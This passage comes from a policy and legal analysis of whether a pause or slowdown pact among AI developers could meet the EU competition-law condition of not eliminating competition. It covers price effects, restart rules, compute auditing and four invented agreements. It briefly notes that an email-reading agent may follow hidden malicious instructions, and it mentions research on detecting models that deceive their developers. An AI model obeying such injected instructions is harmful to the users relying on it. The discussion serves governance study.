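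Token prices can also mislead, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same task. An authority should therefore compare the cost of completed tasks. A model priced at $10 per million tokens that uses 20,000 tokens for a task costs 20 cents, while a model priced at $4 per million that uses 60,000 tokens for the same task costs 24 cents.

Consumer prices have moved much less. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Plus at $20 a month in February 2023 and still charged American subscribers that amount at the end of 2025. Anthropic charged $20 for its comparable plan and Google $19.99. The companies did compete with free versions, usage limits and cheaper plans, such as the one OpenAI introduced in India in August 2025. But nearly identical headline prices over a long period suggest that they competed for subscribers mainly on what the subscription included.

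Developers also compete on other aspects of quality. The last column of the table assumes a strict pause that bans all further training, including fine-tuning.

| Parameter | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 | What a strict pause would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | In April 2025 OpenAI began offering slower answers at half price | Faster chips and better software for running models |
| Reliability | In September 2025 Anthropic explained how three technical faults had made Claude's answers worse | Fewer faults and outages, but the model would keep making the same kinds of mistake |
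| Features | In October 2025 OpenAI launched a web browser built around ChatGPT | New applications and connections to other software |
| Privacy | In August 2025 Anthropic began asking consumers to let it train on their chats | Shorter data storage, European servers and stricter terms |
| Safety | The Future of Life Institute's grades for AI companies in July 2025 ranged from C+ to F | Better filters and monitoring, but no retraining |

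This is a substantial amount of competition. A hospital might well choose a slightly weaker model because its supplier stores data in Europe and has fewer outages. AI companies could also keep improving their products during a pause, because applications can make an existing model much more useful, for instance by letting it search a company's files.

This competition probably matters less to most customers than better models do. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, reported in mid-2025 that 66% of the businesses it surveyed had upgraded to newer models from their existing supplier in the past year, while only 11% had changed supplier. It also found that businesses tended to move to the best new model rather than save money on an older one. Menlo has an interest in the result, and the survey predates the strong open-weight models of 2026. If the pattern still holds, innovation is the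 main parameter of competition for businesses, and the low rate of switching is a reason to doubt that price competition could replace it.

The evidence is more favourable to developers for routine work. Interconnects describes a market in which open models make a task much cheaper once they can perform it, which suggests that price becomes important as soon as several models are good enough. An authority might accept that price competition is enough for routine tasks and still find that competition has been eliminated for the most demanding ones.

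### Whether a frozen frontier would make prices fall

Supporters of a pause could argue that it would increase price competition, because developers that cannot win customers with a better model have to offer a better price. The European Commission made a similar point in *CECED*, where it said that limiting one feature of a product may increase competition on others, including price. But it also said that it could not determine the effect on average prices in advance.

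The result depends on whether the pause lets weaker developers catch up. Suppose company A's model is worth €100 a month to a customer and company B's is worth €80. Each costs €50 a month to supply. B can't charge less than €50 without a loss, and at that price the customer would be €30 better off. A can therefore charge just under €70 and keep the customer. If the pause allows B to fine-tune its model until it is as good as A's, competition pushes the price down towards €50.

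| Situation | Value of the best model | Its price | Customer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict pause, with B still behind | €100 | €70 | €30 |
| B catches up with A | €100 | €50 | €50 |
| No pause, B overtakes A | €120 | €70 | €50 |
| No pause, A then overtakes B | €140 | €70 | €70 |

A strict pause preserves A's advantage, so the models do not become closer substitutes and the price does not fall. A pause that lets others catch up helps the customer as much as the first new model would have. The gains then stop, whereas without a pause they would continue with each new generation. Lower prices can therefore make up for a short pause in innovation better than for a long one.

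The example assumes that A and B compete as hard as they can, but a pause could make them less willing to do so. In an industry with frequent launches, a developer that keeps its price high may lose its customers to a new model before it earns much from the high price, so it may prefer to cut its price now and sign up as many customers as possible. During a pause, it can expect to face the same rivals with the same products next month, and all of them may decide, without any agreement, that a price war is not worth starting.

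A long pause could make developers less likely to undercut each other on price. Suppose four equal developers can share a profit of €100 million each quarter by keeping prices high. A developer that undercuts the others earns the whole €100 million for one quarter, then prices collapse and nobody earns anything. Future profits count for 5% less with each quarter of delay. Without a pause, there is also a 30% chance each quarter that a new model ends the shared profits. A developer that keeps its price high can then expect €25 million ÷ (1 − 0.95 × 0.7), or about €75 million in total, so undercutting is more profitable. If a long pause removes the threat of a new model, the expected total rises to €25 million ÷ (1 − 0.95), or €500 million, and keeping prices high becomes more profitable than undercutting.

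The real effect would be smaller because developers offer different products and negotiate discounts that rivals cannot easily see. In a pause with a known end date, the future profits from keeping prices high are also less certain, so the temptation to undercut grows as the end approaches. Above all, outsiders such as Moonshot can undercut the signatories, which limits how much they gain by keeping prices high. The risk is greatest in a pause that covers every developer, which is also when developers would most need the one-parameter test.

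If developers moved chips from training to serving customers, the extra capacity could push prices down. But as long as demand exceeds capacity, a developer can use all its chips without cutting prices. An authority would therefore have good reason to expect stronger price competition only where weaker signatories may catch up, capacity is plentiful and firms outside the agreement are active. Under a strict pause joined by the whole industry, prices are at least as likely to stay high as to fall.

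### Whether safety research counts as innovation

Developers might also argue that they would still innovate, but would compete to make models safer instead of more capable. *CECED* gives this argument some support, because the Commission welcomed the likelihood that manufacturers would concentrate their research on energy efficiency.

Some safety research clearly improves the product. An AI agent that reads emails may follow malicious instructions hidden in one of them, so a business will pay for an agent that resists such attacks. Businesses will also pay for a model that invents fewer facts or is less likely to delete files by mistake. If developers work on these problems separately and sell the results, they are competing in innovation in the ordinary sense. An authority could measure that competition with the methods it uses for other research.

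Other safety research mainly protects people who are not customers. A method for detecting whether a model is deceiving its developers, or for stopping it from helping to make a pathogen, may have great social value without winning many sales. Such research could help satisfy the first of the four conditions as technical progress, if users share in the benefit. It is weaker evidence that competition remains, because a company that falls behind in it may not lose business.

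Developers may not want to compete on safety research. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published results of tests they had run on each other's public models earlier that summer. Sharing such results is usually sensible, but the more the parties share, the less any of them gains by being first to a finding. They cannot count a joint safety project as competition between them, although they could still compete on how well they apply its results.

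The terms of the pause could also prevent the safety research that is supposed to replace capabilities work, because much of it involves fine-tuning models or training small ones for experiments. Developers who wanted to rely on competition over safety would have to permit that training and let each company sell the resulting improvements. Even then, they would need to show that safety matters enough to customers to keep competition vigorous. On the available evidence, most business customers choose a model for what it can do, and the pause would stop competition over that.

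## Time limits, restart rules and monitoring

A pause that stops competition in innovation for six months does less harm than a permanent one. In the 2023 Horizontal Guidelines, the European Commission accepts that an agreement may still meet the fourth condition if it eliminates competition only for a limited period. Whether developers can rely on this depends on how their pause ends, how it affects competition afterwards and what they learn about one another during it.

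### When competition may stop for a while

The European Commission requires that any elimination of competition last only for a limited time and have "no impact on the development of competition after that period elapses". It gives no maximum length and cites no judgment in support. A three-month pause could therefore fail the second requirement if it drove a developer out of business, while a year-long pause might meet both if it left every developer as strong as before.

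The European Commission's example restricts competition much less than the rule allows. Competitors temporarily limit production of only one variant of a product, which contains an unsustainable ingredient, so that they can launch a sustainable substitute and make consumers aware of it. The Commission thinks such an agreement will generally meet the condition. A similar AI agreement might restrict sales of older models with weak safeguards while customers move to safer replacements, whereas a coordinated pause would hold back the replacements.

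Developers could still rely on the rule, which is not confined to single variants. They could use it to answer paragraph 110 of the 2004 Guidelines, because under the rule even a complete stop to competition in innovation might be acceptable if temporary. But the rule appears in the chapter on sustainability agreements, and an authority could treat the mild example as a guide to the rule's scope. Earlier cases offer modest support. In *Synthetic Fibres*, the Commission counted the agreement's approaching end in its favour, and in the Irish beef case the Court of Justice held that time limits could matter only under the exemption.

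The second requirement can be read in two ways. The better reading is that developers must compete as hard after the restart as they would have without the pause, because the wording refers to the development of competition, not of products. A delay that affects all developers equally is then a harm to users, which belongs under the second condition. On the other reading, the delay itself counts as an impact on later competition. After a six-month pause, the best models might remain about six months less advanced than they would otherwise have been, perhaps for years, so almost no pause could meet the requirement.

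### Lasting effects of a pause

The clearest lasting effect of a pause would be the failure of a developer. A company that depends on investors may be unable to raise money while it has no new model to promise them. Because a pause also cuts the company's training costs, it might easily survive a short one, but a long one would favour developers with other profitable businesses.

A pause also protects the leader from the other signatories. Suppose the leading developer normally has a 30% chance of losing first place in any quarter. Its chance of leading throughout a year is then 0.7 to the power of four, or about 24%. During a year-long pause, only an outsider could overtake it. The technical gap between the signatories may be unchanged at the restart, but the leader will have had a year to sign long contracts and build its model into customers' software. The developers could agree to keep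 contracts short, but they would then be coordinating another commercial term.

If the pause bans only large training runs, much research could continue. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that about half of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, to develop. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail at a larger scale, so each developer would reach the restart with promising methods that it had only partly tested.

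This stockpile helps developers under the fourth condition, because they would still be competing to have the best methods ready, but it is worse for safety. If training efficiency triples during a year-long pause and developers have four times as many chips ready at the end, effective compute jumps 12-fold at once. A staged restart, with a compute cap that rises every quarter, would smooth the jump but prolong the restriction.

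A pause that also banned research would prevent stockpiling but do more lasting damage. Scher estimates that the researchers relevant to frontier AI number in the thousands or tens of thousands, and notes that their skills are rare. If they moved to outsiders, competition from outside would grow, but if they left the field, their old teams might take years to recover. Developers might be tempted to agree not to hire one another's staff during the pause, but that further restriction would need its own justification.

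Developers could also regain computing power at different speeds. A developer that owns its data centres can move chips from serving customers back to training fairly quickly, but one that has let its rental contracts lapse may wait months for new capacity, and by then its rivals may have finished a training run. Developers should plan for these effects before they sign. For example, each could keep its research team and its access to chips, and an independent expert could check halfway through that all of them could still restart.

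### Choosing an end point

A fixed end date fits the Commission's wording best. Everyone knows when competition will resume, and investors can plan for it. But the date may be unrelated to the danger. A six-month pause ends too early if the safety work takes nine months, and makes users wait four months unnecessarily if the work takes two. Renewal can also make the date meaningless, since a six-month pause renewed three times lasts two years. An extension should therefore require fresh evidence and a new decision by each developer. If any developer declines, training should be free to resume.

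A pause that ends when models pass safety tests, as in Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme, is easier to connect to its purpose. But a test that nobody can pass makes a temporary pause permanent, and the Commission does not say whether a period of unknown length counts as limited.

One of the European Commission's examples on information exchange suggests that an agreement can end when a condition is met rather than on a fixed date. In the example, producers of essential medical products share data to prevent shortages, and must stop as soon as the risk is no longer urgent enough to justify cooperation. This gives only limited support to an agreement that holds products back, because the producers share data to increase supply.

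Developers could combine the two approaches by ending the pause when models pass the tests or after nine months, whichever comes first. This gives an authority a definite limit, but the developers have to accept that training may resume before they have solved the problem. If they believe that would be catastrophic, they need legislation, because a private agreement without a final date is the hardest to defend. It would give the signatories the kind of uncontrolled discretion that the Court of Justice criticised in *European Superleague*.

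*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests amending a US statute on joint research, which currently excludes agreements that restrict output, to cover restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk. The process would have to be transparent, time-limited and open to review. The amendment could be limited to specific triggers, such as a newly discovered vulnerability or dangerous capability. Such a law would not bind a European authority, but developers could write the same limits into their agreement.

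### Who decides on the restart

A rule that lets developers restart after passing tests leaves open whether each may restart alone or must wait for the others. If four developers each have an independent 80% chance of passing within six months, the chance that all four pass in that time is about 41%.

| Restart rule | Chance that at least two developers are training again after six months |
|---|---|
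| Each restarts when it passes | 97% |
| All restart once three have passed | 82% |
| All restart once all four have passed | 41% |

Individual restarts preserve the most competition because a developer that solves its safety problem first gains a lead, which also gives every developer a reason to work on safety quickly. Under the middle rule, a developer whose model had failed could resume training along with the rest, which defeats the purpose of the test. Under the last rule, the slowest developer delays the other three. The developers' test results may not be independent, because a badly designed test could stop all four.

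Requiring all four to vote for a restart would be worse still. A developer that had fallen behind could block the others while it caught up, and the leader could do the same while it signed up customers. Developers can avoid this by making restart automatic unless an independent assessor finds that a model has failed criteria the developers set in advance. The assessor should give reasons, and a developer should be able to appeal quickly to someone else.

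One company can also block another at the start of a pause. Felstead notes that the mutual-auditor version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme may work like a coordinated limit on output, because one company's failed test suppresses another's production. A struggling developer might submit a reckless experimental model for testing to stop the leaders. The auditor should therefore stop another company only after finding the same dangerous ability in that company's own model.

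Developers might prefer a public authority to decide when the pause ends, but official encouragement would not protect them, as the Irish beef processors found. They would also remain responsible for the pause if a regulator merely agreed to announce the restart date.

### What monitoring requires

Developers are unlikely to stop training unless they can check that their rivals have stopped too. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) groups the proposed verification methods into checks on chip activity, audits of declared training runs, limits built into hardware, prior authorisation, and moving chips into monitored facilities. Most of the research on these methods concerns treaties between states. A pact between companies could rely on somewhat weaker checks, because a company is less able than a government to hide a data centre.

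*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines three tasks, the first of which is finding the chips. Inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Chips could eventually report their own location, but they would need better protection against tampering.

The second task is to show that nobody is using the chips for a large training run. A developer can keep a register of what its chips do, and an auditor can check whether the unexplained chip time is enough for a violation. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 216 million chip-hours, and the auditor can account for 95% of them. If each chip performs a thousand trillion useful operations a second, the remaining 5% is enough for a training run of about 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the AI Act's threshold for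 systemic risk. To rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP, the auditor would have to account for about 98.7% of the chip-hours.

An auditor could check the register by re-running some of the declared work in a data centre that all the parties trust, but this exposes the developer's code. Scher and Thiergart describe a less intrusive method, which is to slow the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal links but an external link too slow for the data that chips must exchange in a large training run. The group could still run models that answer customers' questions. Auditors would need physical access but would not need to see any code. Better methods of training across distant data centres could weaken this check.

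The third task is to ensure that test results are genuine. A developer could pass by submitting a safer model than the one it is building. Some chips have secure areas that can run only code both sides have approved, without showing either side the other's data. These areas can help confirm that the tested model is the one being built, but Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of testing is immature. In 2024 they judged that most of the verification methods they studied needed years of development.

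A pause on research needs far more intrusive monitoring than a pause on large training runs. Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms, including full-time auditors inside companies, monitoring software on employees' devices, AI review of code and advance registration of research plans. The US nuclear regulator has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, which is a precedent for full-time auditors. A wider pause also requires monitors to know more about what each developer plans to build next.

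### What rivals could learn

The European Commission regards information as commercially sensitive if a company in a competitive market would protect it to maintain its position. Its examples of exchanges that restricted competition by object in individual cases include those about current and future capacity, commercial strategy and the characteristics of future products. Monitoring a pause could involve exchanging all three kinds of information.

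| What the auditor checks | What a rival could infer from the details | What the signatories need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Number and use of chips | How much spare capacity a developer has to win new customers | Whether it kept to the limit |
| Size and dates of training runs | When its next model will be ready | Whether it broke the pause |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | How advanced its unreleased model is | Whether it may resume training |
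| Research plans and code | Its future features and methods | Whether it ran a prohibited project |

Sharing details about chip use and release dates could weaken competition even in areas that the pause leaves open. If company A learns that company B's chips are fully occupied, A knows that B cannot easily take its customers, so A has less reason to offer them a discount. If A also learns that B will have no new model before June, A can keep its price high through May. Checking a pause requires no information about prices, so the developers should exclude prices from the monitoring.

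Developers want monitoring because it shows who has broken the agreement, and competition authorities are suspicious of it for the same reason. The European Commission explains that information exchange can stabilise a cartel by showing which members to punish, and it assesses such monitoring as part of the cartel. The legality of monitoring a pause therefore depends largely on whether the pause itself qualifies for the exemption, and good safeguards cannot make an unlawful pause lawful.

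Private meetings are particularly risky because a single exchange can be enough for an infringement. The European Commission presumes that a company uses sensitive information it receives from a competitor unless the company publicly objects or reports the disclosure. If one chief executive mentions a launch date at a safety meeting, the others should object at once and have the objection recorded. Lawyers can help by checking the agenda and attending.

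Public statements are not automatically safer. The European Commission advises companies not to announce strategic steps that depend on what their competitors do. "We will stay paused as long as our rivals do" is such a statement. In one of the Commission's examples, a chief executive says on an earnings call that she would follow any price increase her competitors announced, which the Commission treats as a possible invitation to collude. Anthropic's June statement about slowing down is similarly conditional, although it concerns safety and could be useful to the public.

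Test results are easier to share for models that are already on sale. In another of the European Commission's examples, competitors may compare historical information about their existing products' environmental qualities, but risk breaking competition law if they discuss products in development. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic limited their 2025 joint tests to public models. Yet a pause is meant to stop dangerous models before release, so its monitors need access to unreleased models.

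### Safeguards and their limits

An independent auditor is the most useful safeguard, because it can see the details without passing them on. For this purpose, the European Commission recommends trustees or "clean teams" of employees who have no role in commercial decisions. A trustee is better suited to a pause, since each company's clean team would still handle its rivals' secrets. The auditor could send the signatories a yes or no on whether each developer had complied.

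Even a pass-or-fail result can reveal a lot about a rival. If the auditor announces that an unnamed developer's model has failed a test for advanced hacking, the other three learn that a rival has reached that level, and they may be able to guess which one. The auditor could reduce this leak by telling a developer to stop only when its own model fails, but the others would then get no warning about a danger they may soon face.

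The auditor also has to be independent in practice. If the developers choose and pay it, it may hesitate to fail a large client, and its staff may hope to work for one later. Using an intermediary does not remove liability. Under the European Commission's guidance, companies can infringe Article 101 by exchanging information through a third party, and the third party can also be liable if it knowingly contributes to an anticompetitive aim. An auditor that passed roadmaps between developers could therefore expose both them and itself to liability.

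Aggregating data conceals less about each developer than it would in a larger industry. If two developers learn that together they use 200,000 chips, the one using 120,000 knows that the other uses 80,000. With four developers, each can work out only the total for the other three, but the European Commission warns that even aggregated data can support collusion among a few large companies. They may need to know only that one of them has deviated, even if they can't tell which.

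In past cases the European Commission has treated company data more than a year old as historical, although the right age depends on the industry. But if developers had to wait a year for data, they would learn of a violation long after a six-month pause had ended. The auditor therefore needs current data, while the signatories can wait for the detailed figures. Some details should remain secret even then, because a training method can still be valuable after a year.

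Outsiders may also suffer if the signatories share valuable safety data only among themselves. The European Commission suggests fair and open access as a remedy for this kind of exclusion. That works for test methods and incident reports, but a detailed account of how a model helps make a pathogen is too dangerous to circulate widely. Developers could share the defensive measures without that account, if the two can be separated.

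Whistleblowers are a useful supplement to auditors because they can report violations without giving rivals regular information. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which offers informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI pact could offer similar rewards for reports to its auditor. But employees may not recognise a violation, and a small team can keep one secret.

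A right to leave preserves some competitive pressure, since each signatory knows that another could resume training, but only if developers can actually use it. A developer that would forfeit a large deposit or lose access to shared safety research by leaving may stay only to avoid that loss. The notice period also matters, as it did in the Trans-Atlantic Agreement, because it gives the other members time to talk a developer out of leaving. If a developer could instead give notice to the auditor in confidence, the others would learn of its departure only when it took effect. They would then have little time to respond, and the pause might not last long enough to make anyone safer.

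## The condition applied to four model agreements

Legal scholars have discussed whether AI developers may cooperate on safety, but they have written very little about how much competition such cooperation must preserve. For EU law, Hua and Belfield offer the most detailed analysis. This section starts from their work and the American debate, and tests four invented agreements against the fourth condition.

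### How Hua and Belfield judge cooperation under EU law

Hua and Belfield examine fourteen forms of cooperation, from rewards for people who find safety flaws to the promise in OpenAI's charter to assist a rival. They believe companies can avoid serious legal trouble by structuring their cooperation carefully, but the forms closest to a slowdown are among the riskiest.

| Form of cooperation | Their assessment | How companies could reduce the risk |
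|---|---|---|
| One developer stops competing and helps the leader | Risky, especially if the developer was close to success itself | Start early and move its researchers to safety work instead of dismissing them |
| Developers warn rivals before releasing a model | Possibly a restriction by object, since rivals could use the warning to agree on a delay | Send the plans to an independent body with fixed criteria |
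| Developers adopt norms on publishing or releasing dangerous work | Usually lawful as voluntary guidance, but a ban may be a restriction by object | Release the work to a trusted circle or leave out the dangerous parts |
| Developers inspect one another's safety work | Risky, because inspectors could learn a rival's research plans | Use an independent auditor |

Hua and Belfield assess the fourth condition by asking whether enough other companies would still be competing to develop advanced AI. They would check this both in the market for existing technology and in innovation. Strong outsiders make an agreement more likely to be lawful but less effective, a problem Hua and Belfield call a "catch-22". They propose slowing the race considerably while leaving some competitors outside the agreement. They expect some companies to refuse to join anyway, but those companies must be strong enough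 to compete with the members.

For mutual inspections, they consider it enough that some competitors stay outside the scheme. That test is reasonable for inspections, which do not stop anyone's research, but it would be too lenient for a pause. In the Trans-Atlantic shipping case, outsiders carried about a quarter of the trade and still could not put real pressure on the members.

Hua and Belfield advise developers to cooperate early, reasoning that an agreement removes more competition if each party could soon have launched a product independently. This advice is hard for today's developers to follow. The leading AI companies already sell competing models and are working on the next ones, so a slowdown now would come late. Hua and Belfield also doubted that new companies could enter the race, except perhaps large ones from neighbouring markets, as Amazon has since done.

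Hua and Belfield relied on European Commission rules that the Commission replaced in 2023. They therefore could not consider its newer guidance that vigorous competition on one important parameter may be enough, or that competition may stop for a limited period. Either point could decide whether a slowdown agreement qualifies for the exemption.

### What carries over from the American debate

Felstead ranks four pause designs by their risk under American law. A contract between developers is the riskiest, because courts usually condemn agreements to limit output "per se", without considering the parties' reasons. If developers use a mutual auditor instead, they have a better chance of persuading a court to apply the "rule of reason", under which it weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

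A safety defence could fail even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of antitrust law. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored AI pause triggered by test results, because the risks it addresses are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not parties to any transaction.

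A court may not accept developers' description of a pause as voluntary. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the Californian subscribers based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust waiver.

Felstead's ranking is of little use for the EU's fourth condition. EU law has no exact equivalent of per se condemnation, because even a restriction by object can in principle qualify for the exemption. A contract and a mutual auditor could also stop the same training runs, and they would then leave the same amount of competition even if an American court treated them very differently.

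The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether agreements to slow AI for safety need special protection, and published their answers anonymously. Some experts wanted no change to the law. One argued that major developers had already shown they lack the incentive to keep AI safe, and preferred regulation in advance. Another thought a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety under existing law.

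The most common answer was to reject an exemption but welcome guidance from the authorities, such as letters about specific projects. One expert in this group warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another expert objected to weighing safety against lost competition at all, because the authorities lack the expertise and would soon face demands to consider other social goals. At least one would accept an exemption, fearing a "slippery slope" if companies coordinated without clear limits. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have more room to cooperate than the argument over a waiver suggests.

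The American experts objected to a new exemption from Congress, so their objections do not apply directly to the EU exemption, which is already in the treaty. The objection to weighing safety against competition is relevant to the second condition but not to the fourth, which involves no such weighing.

The warning about misuse of safety does apply in Europe. Hua and Belfield cite the Commission's 2011 *Consumer Detergents* decision, in which companies cooperating on environmental protection went on to form a cartel. The wish for guidance is also relevant, because since 2022 the Commission has been willing to consider informal guidance letters on a wider range of new legal questions. Developers could ask for a letter before signing, but it would not bind a court.

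### What the four agreements have in common

Each of the four invented agreements is a signed contract, so nobody disputes that an agreement exists. An independent auditor checks compliance without passing on confidential plans, and every developer sets its own prices. The first three conditions are assumed to be met. This is generous, especially for a short pause, but it isolates the question of how much competition survives.

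The members of Agreement A are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. The other three agreements add Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral and Amazon, and so cover nearly every frontier developer. The analysis starts from the market in early December 2026, when the best open-weight model was about three months behind the leaders and Amazon's best model was about six months behind. Examples that depend on a rate of progress use the assumption that time horizons start at 27 hours and double every 3.6 months.

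### Agreement A: a three-month pause by the four leaders

The auditor finds a dangerous ability in one company's model, and all four companies stop training general-purpose models for three months. This arrangement resembles the scheme in Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing*, except that training resumes automatically on a fixed date. The companies keep selling their existing models, and their researchers may run small experiments.

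During the three-month pause, the companies that make the most capable models would not compete to build better ones. Under paragraph 110 of the 2004 Guidelines, an authority could refuse the exemption for that reason alone. It could add that companies outside the agreement offer little help to customers who rule out Chinese models, since Amazon's model would still be about three months behind the leaders' on the last day of the pause.

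The developers can reply that competition stops only briefly and that outsiders still exert competitive pressure. If Moonshot maintains its pace, it catches up just as the pause ends, so the leaders know they could lose their lead if they wait any longer. The leaders also continue to compete on price, speed and service. A three-month pause is unlikely to bankrupt a large developer or break up its research team, which helps the developers show that competition would recover fully.

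This agreement is more likely than not to meet the fourth condition, but one can be only moderately confident because the developers rely heavily on the Commission's guidance on temporary stops, which no court has applied to a halt in innovation. If Moonshot and Amazon also joined, the odds of meeting it would be close to even, because the developers could no longer point to strong competitors outside the agreement.

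A standing agreement, under which each new failed test triggers another pause, would also be harder to defend. Suppose each of the four companies tests two models a year, and each model has a 10% chance of failing. The chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.9^8, or about 57%. There would be 0.8 failures a year on average, so three-month pauses would take up an average of up to 2.4 months a year for as long as the agreement lasted.

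The agreement would probably fail the condition if the four companies could extend the pause by a vote. They could then stop competing for as long as they liked, and the agreement could fail even if they never used that power.

### Agreement B: a two-year cap on training runs

Nearly all frontier developers agree to use no more than 10^27 FLOP to train any one model. The total includes fine-tuning, so nobody can avoid the cap by splitting a training run into stages. A developer with 100,000 chips, each performing a thousand trillion useful operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach the cap.

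The cap's effect depends on how quickly training runs would otherwise have grown. Suppose the largest run used 10^25 FLOP in 2023 and the size has quadrupled every year since. The largest run in 2026 would use 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and developers would reach the cap about four months later. In 2028, the largest run without the cap would be about ten times the permitted size. If training efficiency also triples each year, effective compute would grow 14-fold from 2026 to 2028 with the cap and 144-fold without it.

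That is a large loss for users, but developers can still compete to build better models. A company that finds a better algorithm can use it at once and win customers from its rivals. The cap also gives smaller developers a chance to catch up, because it holds back their largest competitors. A company with 20,000 chips would need about 19 months to use 10^27 FLOP on one model, so the cap hardly restricts it. All developers can still choose their own prices and release dates. In *CECED*, the washing-machine agreement, the Commission granted an exemption even though the parties eventually held about 95% of the market.

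An authority could answer that the washing-machine makers remained free to build machines as efficient as they could, whereas this cap blocks one of the main ways to improve a model. Almost no strong competitor remains outside the agreement to train a larger model, so nearly all competitive pressure has to come from the signatories. The developers could hardly call the restriction brief, since two years is long enough for time horizons to double more than six times at the assumed rate.

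The agreement probably meets the condition, because it reduces competition in innovation without eliminating it. But confidence in this conclusion is low, because it depends on how much developers can improve their models without larger training runs, which they may not know when they sign. If better algorithms bring only small gains at a fixed scale, the developers may be left with similar models and little to compete on except price and service.

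Applying the same limit to all the computation a developer uses for research in a year would probably reverse the result. A company that trained one model of the maximum size would have no computation left for experiments until the following year. It could no longer respond to the limit on scale by searching harder for better methods, and that response is the main reason the original agreement leaves enough competition.

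### Agreement C: a permanent capability ceiling

The same group agrees never to build a general-purpose model with a time horizon above 40 hours. At the assumed rate of progress, the leaders reach that ceiling in about two months. A developer three months behind reaches it in about five months, and one six months behind in about eight.

For those first eight months, the agreement may help competition, because the weaker developers catch up while the leaders wait. Afterwards, the signatories can compete only on price, speed, reliability and applications.

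The developers' best argument is that customers could gain from strong price competition between several equally capable models. They can cite the Commission's one-important-parameter test. They can also point out that a newcomer would be free to exceed the ceiling, and that the chance to sell the only model above it would attract investors.

This argument is unlikely to succeed. Business customers seem to choose models mainly for their capabilities, and the developers have permanently agreed not to compete on capabilities beyond a fixed level. The agreement resembles the German carmakers' understanding not to clean exhaust better than the law required. A newcomer would need enormous amounts of money and computing power even to reach that fixed level, and the signatories could invite it to join the agreement once it got close.

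This agreement most likely fails the fourth condition, though a court might apply the one-important-parameter test literally and accept price competition as sufficient. Adding an end date would help, but probably not enough. Under a two-year ceiling, even the developers furthest behind would reach the limit after eight months, and no developer could exceed it for the remaining 16.

Narrowing the ceiling to one dangerous ability, such as giving detailed help with making biological weapons, would probably reverse the result, even with no end date. The developers could keep improving their models at programming, research and other tasks, although a badly designed test might also block useful work in biology.

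### Agreement D: a 90-day hold before each release

Nearly all frontier developers may train any model, but once a new model finishes training, they must test it for at least 90 days before offering it to customers. The rule does not apply to security fixes or other small updates.

Users receive every new model later, but the delay does not grow. Without the 90-day wait, the best model on the market at any time would have a time horizon about 1.8 times as long. If the developers would have tested for 30 days anyway, the agreement adds only 60 days, and the ratio falls to about 1.5.

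Competition in innovation continues during the hold. Because each model has its own waiting period, the first developer to finish is still the first to launch. Developers also remain free to compete on price, features and the quality of their safety testing.

An authority could object that the agreement slows competitors' responses. Suppose a company sees a rival's new product and needs two months to train a better one. With the hold, customers wait five months instead of two, and the rival can charge a high price for longer. Almost every frontier developer follows the same rule, so customers have few other sources of a newer model.

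Access to testing is a more serious concern. Hua and Belfield argue that if a standard covers much of an industry, outsiders must be able to find out what it requires and comply with it. If customers begin to insist on the 90-day test, a start-up will need approved testers as much as OpenAI does. Developers should therefore publish the requirements and make sure newcomers can use the testers on the same terms.

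With those safeguards, one can be fairly confident that the agreement meets the fourth condition. The hardest part of the exemption to satisfy is probably showing that every model needs the full 90 days.

The likely result would reverse if the other signatories had to approve each release. They could then block a competitor's better model and call it a safety precaution. FIFA and UEFA had a similar power over new football competitions, and the Court of Justice objected that no clear criteria limited it. Having independent testers apply published criteria would avoid most of this problem.

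### The four agreements compared

| | A: three-month pause | B: compute cap | C: capability ceiling | D: 90-day hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | Four leaders | Nearly all frontier developers | Nearly all frontier developers | Nearly all frontier developers |
| **Innovation competition lost** | Nearly all among the four, temporarily | Competition through larger training runs | Competition to exceed the ceiling | Little, but responses to rivals take longer |
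| **Parameters left open** | Price, speed, service and applications | Price, algorithms, data and release dates | Price, speed, reliability and applications | Price, research, features and extra testing |
| **Outsiders** | Moonshot could catch up by the end | Few | Few, but newcomers may exceed the ceiling | Few, and newcomers need access to testers |
| **Duration** | Three months | Two years | Permanent | Permanent rule, 90 days per model |
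| **Best argument for exemption** | Competition soon resumes | Developers can still build better models | Price competition could be vigorous | The first to finish is still the first to launch |
| **Best argument against** | The main innovators all stop at once | Almost nobody can train a larger model | Nobody in the group can offer a more capable model | Customers have few sources of newer models |
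| **Likelier result on the fourth condition** | Meets it | Meets it | Fails | Meets it |
| **Confidence** | Moderate | Low | Fairly high | Fairly high |
| **Change that would reverse the result** | The four can vote to extend the pause | The limit covers all research computation | The ceiling covers only one dangerous ability | Rivals must approve each release |

Three of the agreements cover almost the same developers, but only the capability ceiling probably fails the condition. Under the compute cap and the 90-day hold, a developer can still attract customers by building a more capable model than its rivals, but under the ceiling this becomes impossible once everyone has reached it. Wide coverage is still a risk, because customers then depend almost entirely on competition among the signatories.

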